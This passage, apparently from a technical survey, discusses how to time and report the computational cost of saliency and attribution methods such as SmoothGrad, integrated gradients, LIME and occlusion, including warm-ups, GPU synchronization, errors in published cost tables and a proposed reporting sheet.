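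| Method | Time per map | Multiple of plain gradients | Computation the algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 ms | 0.66 | One gradient per noisy copy |
| Input × Gradient | 22.1 ms | 0.69 | One gradient |
| Plain gradients | 31.9 ms | 1 | One gradient |
| GradientSHAP | 32.7 ms | 1.03 | One gradient per draw |
| VarGrad | 40.4 ms | 1.27 | One gradient per noisy copy |
| Integrated gradients | 479.6 ms | 15 | One gradient per step |
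| RISE | 669.9 ms | 21 | One forward pass per mask |
| LIME | 1,488.1 ms | 47 | One forward pass per sample |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 ms | 345 | One forward pass per position |

SmoothGrad took a third less time than plain gradients, even though it computes at least one gradient and so can't need less computation. Input × Gradient should take almost exactly as long as plain gradients, as it did on both language models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. VarGrad took nearly twice as long as SmoothGrad, although both need the same gradients for the same number of copies.

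The paper doesn't state the number of noisy copies, whether there were warm-up runs, or whether the program waited for the GPU before reading the clock. The causes are therefore a matter of inference, and there are at least four candidates:

- **Batching.** A GPU can process five noisy copies in little more time than one. This would explain why SmoothGrad took about as long as plain gradients, but not why it was faster.
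- **Start-up time.** The first calls to a network are slow, and plain gradients come first in the paper's list of methods. If they also ran first, they may have absorbed this cost. The gap of 11 milliseconds over 1,000 images amounts to 11 seconds per network, which is a lot for start-up alone unless the timer also covered loading the model.
- **Reading the clock too early.** A program can record a time before the GPU has finished, and the remaining work then counts towards whatever it times next.
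- **Changes in the machine.** Other programs may have used the GPU or the processor while some of the methods ran.

The ranking of the methods that took between 20 and 40 milliseconds is therefore unreliable. Timing errors are unlikely to explain the much larger gap between these methods and occlusion, although the size of that gap depends on the occlusion settings. The paper describes occlusion as about 500 times as slow as SmoothGrad. Occlusion was 345 times as slow as plain gradients.

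Myana and colleagues left SmoothGrad out of their comparison of time per step. They said it was extremely slow because it repeats the whole explanation for each noisy copy of the input.

### A timing procedure

1. Fix the model, the inputs, the output to explain, the GPU, the numerical precision and the software versions, and use the same ones for every method.
2. Run each method a few times without timing it, using the same batch size as in the timed runs.
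3. Wait for the GPU to finish all earlier work, start the clock, compute the map, wait for the GPU again, and stop the clock.
4. Time at least 100 inputs, alternating between methods so that slow changes in the machine affect them all. Report the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
5. Measure the latency, which is the wait for a single map, with one input at a time. Separately measure the throughput, which is the number of maps per second when the program explains many inputs together.
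6. Reset the GPU's memory counter before each method and record the peak, together with the batch size.
7. Count the input rows that go forward and backward through the model. A batch of 32 counts as 32.
8. Include every stage from the input to the finished map, such as segmentation and regression. Report one-off costs, such as training an explainer, on a separate line.

### Hardware and default settings

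Methods that do the same amount of work can have different run times if they run on different GPUs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods that trace a language model's output to its training documents instead of to its input features. Two of the methods did the same work for each saved copy of the model, but their median times were 8.1 and 24.1 hours because most of the large jobs for one of them ran on newer GPUs. For a fair comparison, the researchers used only jobs from a single machine with A100 GPUs.

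Some studies keep every method at its default settings. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this because automated machine-learning systems can't practically tune an explainer for every model. For a whole test set of tabular data, integrated gradients took about 2 seconds, LIME 15 and SHAP 33. These times are useful estimates for someone who will keep the defaults, but a new version of the library could change the defaults and therefore the times.

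Reports should also specify which variant of a method was timed. "SHAP" in that study means DeepExplainer, which combines DeepLIFT with background data and needs access to the network's layers. Its time of 33 seconds doesn't indicate how long KernelSHAP would take.

### Warm-ups and synchronization

When a program first calls a network, the software has to set up the GPU, reserve memory and perhaps test several kernels. If the first map takes 2 seconds and each later one takes 20 milliseconds, the mean over 100 maps is 39.8 milliseconds, nearly double the usual time, while the median is 20. Untimed warm-up runs remove most of this error, and reporting the median limits the effect of any slow runs that remain.

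Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, used warm-ups when they compared variants of CAM for explaining a skin-lesion classifier. CAM preceded Grad-CAM and needs no backward pass. For each timing, they ran a batch of 16 images twice without timing it, then timed five repeats and reported the mean.

Even with warm-ups, the same CAM calculation averaged 45.4, 43.2 and 44.0 milliseconds in three separate sessions. The variants added only 0.005 to 0.2 milliseconds, so the largest difference between sessions was more than ten times the largest added time. Dehghani and colleagues could still measure these small additions because they timed the extra processing on its own and compared each variant only with CAM in the same session. They didn't report the spread of the five repeats. They also didn't take these times on a microcontroller,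 the kind of small device they have in mind, where the ratios might be different.

Synchronization is necessary because a program sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. Suppose the program takes 3 milliseconds to send the work for one gradient, and the GPU finishes 17 milliseconds later. If the program stops the timer right after sending the work, it records 3 milliseconds instead of 20, and the next measurement may include the remaining 17. Copying the finished map to main memory also forces the program to wait, so a timer that includes the copy doesn't have this problem.

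*Beyond Output Faithfulness* describes a good procedure for timing masking methods. The researchers synchronized the GPU at the start and end of each measurement, ran one warm-up image and averaged over 100 others. They excluded the time to load the model and data, and the forward pass that selects the class to explain. Excluding that pass makes almost no difference to the measured time of a method with thousands of passes. But Grad-CAM takes little more than one forward pass, so a separate pass to select the class would nearly double its time.

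### One map or many

Latency and throughput can give very different ratios between two methods. Take the feature-ablation example again, with its 197 forward passes in one batch, and assume that a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass:

| | Plain gradients | Feature ablation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | 2 | 197 | 99 |
| Time for one photograph | 20 ms | 206 ms | 10 |
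| Time per photograph, 32 photographs | 2.6 ms | 206 ms | 80 |

For a single photograph, feature ablation takes only ten times as long as plain gradients, because its masked copies make good use of the GPU while a single gradient doesn't. With 32 photographs, the gradient computations can also be batched, and the ratio rises to 80. The first ratio is relevant to a doctor waiting for one map, and the second to someone explaining a whole dataset.

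The spread also matters more for some methods than others. *Extremal Contours* (2025) introduces a method that adjusts an outline around the important part of an image until the result stops improving. On ten images, it took 8.6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2.5, because some images needed more adjustments. Integrated gradients, which has a fixed number of steps, took 0.099 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.005. Someone planning around the slower method needs to know its 95th-percentile runtime, and ten images are too few to estimate that well.

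### Separating the stages

A method's total running time can hide which part is slow. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports the time and peak memory of each stage, separating fitting a model of how the features influence one another from calculating the scores. With a more flexible version of that model, fitting, which is done only once, took about ten times as much time and memory, but scoring slowed only moderately.

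The paper also compares its method with one that repeats the integration for every baseline. With the repetition, scoring took about a hundred times as long, but peak memory barely changed because the program can process the baselines one at a time.

Timing an explainer that does no useful work helps to find overhead. Klotz and colleagues timed a method that fills the map with random numbers, and it took 0.04 seconds. Grad-CAM took three times as long in the same study, so a good part of its time may go to handling data rather than explaining the prediction. The same overhead is negligible compared with LIME's runtime.

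### Equal budget or equal error

There are two fair ways to compare methods that estimate the same quantity. An equal-budget comparison gives each method the same amount of computation and measures its error. An equal-error comparison sets an acceptable error and measures how much computation each method needs to reach it.

For example, two of the integration rules for integrated gradients have the same target on the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$ from 0 to 1, where the exact score is 0.993:

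| Comparison | End of each step | Midpoint | Advantage of the midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with 5 gradients | 0.415 | 0.040 | 10 times smaller |
| Error with 20 gradients | 0.119 | 0.0026 | 46 times smaller |
| Gradients needed for an error below 0.1 | 24 | 4 | 6 times fewer |
| Gradients needed for an error below 0.01 | 248 | 11 | 23 times fewer |

The midpoint rule does better in every comparison, but its advantage ranges from 6 to 46 times. The advantage varies because the midpoint rule's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps here, while the other rule's error is inversely proportional to the number of steps. A graph of error against computation, with several budgets for each method, shows how the advantage changes. The equal-budget result is more relevant when a user has a fixed time limit, and the equal-error result is more relevant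 when the map has to reach a certain accuracy.

Both designs need a reference value for measuring error. In the example, this is the exact answer. For a real network, it can be the result of a much longer run of the same method. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, check a 200-step map against one with 2,000 steps.

The budget should be in seconds as well as model passes if the methods do different amounts of computation besides those passes. For example, BayesLIME took about 130 times as long as LIME for the same number of queries.

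One method can take longer than another only because it runs more steps. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, SAMP took about 12 seconds per image and Spectral IG took about 1.2. SAMP sets its number of steps automatically and used 2,040 on average, while Spectral IG used 200. Both took about 6 milliseconds per step, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the number of steps. The comparison doesn't show how good SAMP's maps would be with 200 steps.

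### Methods with different target quantities

Neither design can show which method is better when the methods estimate different quantities. At $x = 1$ on the same curve, the plain gradient is 0.034, which the software calculates with one gradient and essentially no error. The midpoint rule needs 11 gradients to get within 0.01 of the integrated-gradients score of 0.993. Plain gradients would therefore rank first in both an equal-budget and an equal-error comparison, even though their score misses almost all of the rise in output. Each method's error is relative to its own target, so a small error doesn't show that the target suits the user's question.

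Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods treat absent features the same way and share a baseline, a path and a distribution of perturbations. This is a little too strong. The gap between 0.034 and 0.993 does show that the model's output is nearly flat at the input and steeper along the path to it, though it doesn't show that either calculation is wrong.

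They also suggest an order for investigating disagreements. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares how they treat absent features and which baselines they use. Next, the user measures each method's approximation error against a longer run. The user should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match.

To compare methods with different targets, researchers need an outside measure of usefulness, such as an insertion score or success at finding a known fault in a model. They can run each method with several compute budgets and plot that measure against time. ERIG, the method of Myana and colleagues, took 1.98 milliseconds per step, and ordinary integrated gradients took 1.59, so ERIG saves time only if it reaches the same score in fewer than 80% of the steps.

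### Errors in published cost tables

Pass counts don't depend on the GPU, so they are a useful check on measured times. But the published counts are not always right. The table compares some entries from Captum's comparison matrix and from Sarpong and Commey's survey with counts that follow from the algorithms:

| Method and source | Published count for one map | Count from the algorithm | Example |
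|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, Sarpong and Commey | Samples × features | Coalitions × background rows | 1,500 coalitions, 12 columns, 40 rows: 18,000 published, 60,000 derived |
| GradientSHAP, Sarpong and Commey | Steps × samples | Draws | 50 steps, 50 samples: 2,500 published, 50 derived |
| DeepLIFT, Captum | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward | The baseline also needs a forward pass |
| DeepLIFT with several baselines, Captum | Steps | Baselines | DeepLIFT has no steps |
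| Guided Grad-CAM, Captum | 1 | 2 backward | It multiplies two maps |
| Occlusion, Captum | Features | Patch positions, plus 1 | Colour photograph, 29-pixel patch, stride 3: 150,528 published, 4,357 derived |
| SmoothGrad, Captum | Features × copies | Copies | Colour photograph, 5 copies: 752,640 published, 5 derived |
| Reading a layer's values, Captum | Forward and backward | Forward only | No gradient involved |
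| Exact Shapley values, Captum | Features × orders | At most one per coalition | 12 features: 5.7 billion published, 4,096 derived |

The formula published for KernelSHAP, samples times features, probably belongs to permutation sampling, where it is roughly correct. For a 12-column table, it overstates the number of model evaluations KernelSHAP needs by a factor of 12 with a single baseline, and gives less than a third of the true number with 40 background rows.

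The GradientSHAP entry matches a program that runs integrated gradients separately for each baseline, but GradientSHAP does not do this. Captum's own entry for the method is one pass per sample, which agrees with the derivation.

The entry for exact Shapley values is correct only if the program never reuses an output. Captum's matrix has no rows for KernelSHAP, LIME or LRP.

Complexity formulas can also hide differences that a user would notice. Sarpong and Commey give plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM the same complexity of one forward and one backward pass. In practice, Grad-CAM can take about as much computation as one forward pass, plain gradients about two, and DeepLIFT about three.

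The survey also describes the methods as spanning seven orders of magnitude, up to the $2^d$ evaluations for exact Shapley values. That is true for about 23 features, but the range is less than four orders of magnitude for 12 features and 15 for 50 superpixels.

### A reporting sheet

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency maps. It covers:

1. the model and the output explained
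2. the features and how the map displays them
3. the baseline
4. the treatment of absent features
5. the path or sampling design
6. the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
7. the approximation, including sample sizes and seeds
8. tests with randomized weights or labels
9. a measure of accuracy or stability
10. known weaknesses

Most of the checklist's entries affect computation, repeatability or settings, but none covers hardware, running time or memory. One of its two filled-in examples, for integrated gradients on ResNet-50, lists a blurred baseline, 200 steps and an integration error below 1%. A reader can work out that each map required 200 gradient evaluations, but not how long they took.

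The one-page sheet below adds the missing entries. It leaves out the mathematical properties, which mostly follow from the method and its settings. The repeatability entry comes from the rerun protocol described earlier, and the sensitivity entry comes from the protocol for varying one setting over a stated range. The example values are invented and describe LIME on a photograph classifier.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
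|---|---|---|
| Model and output | Network, class, raw score or probability | ResNet-50, raw score for "chihuahua" |
| Features and display | Unit that gets a score, any rescaling | 50 SLIC superpixels, signed scores, no rescaling |
| Absent features | Baseline, fill value or background data | Mean colour of the photograph |
| Other defining settings | Every value, including defaults | Kernel width 0.25, cosine distance, all superpixels kept |
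| Precision settings | Samples or steps, error against a longer run | 1,000 samples, median error 0.010 against 100,000 |
| Repeatability | Deterministic or random, seeds, noise floor | Random, seeds 0 to 4, noise floor 0.014 |
| Sensitivity | Setting varied, range, effect | 25 to 100 superpixels, top region moved in 30% of 50 photographs |
| Computation | Forward and backward passes per map | 1,000 forward, 0 backward |
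| Latency | Median, 5th and 95th percentiles, stages included | 1.4 s (1.3 to 1.6), with segmentation and regression |
| Throughput | Maps per minute, batch size | 45 per minute, batches of 50 masked images |
| Peak memory | Highest use during one map | 0.5 GB |
| One-off costs | Training, tuning, fitting | 2 hours of tuning on 100 other photographs |
| Hardware and software | GPU, precision, versions, timing method | A100, 32-bit, library versions, 3 warm-ups, GPU synchronized |
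| Checks on the map | Randomized weights, accuracy score and its settings | Map changes with random weights, insertion score 0.69 from a blurred start |
| Known weaknesses | Problems likely in this use | Masked photographs look unlike the training data |

Unknown values should be marked "not measured" rather than left out, so that readers don't assume a default.
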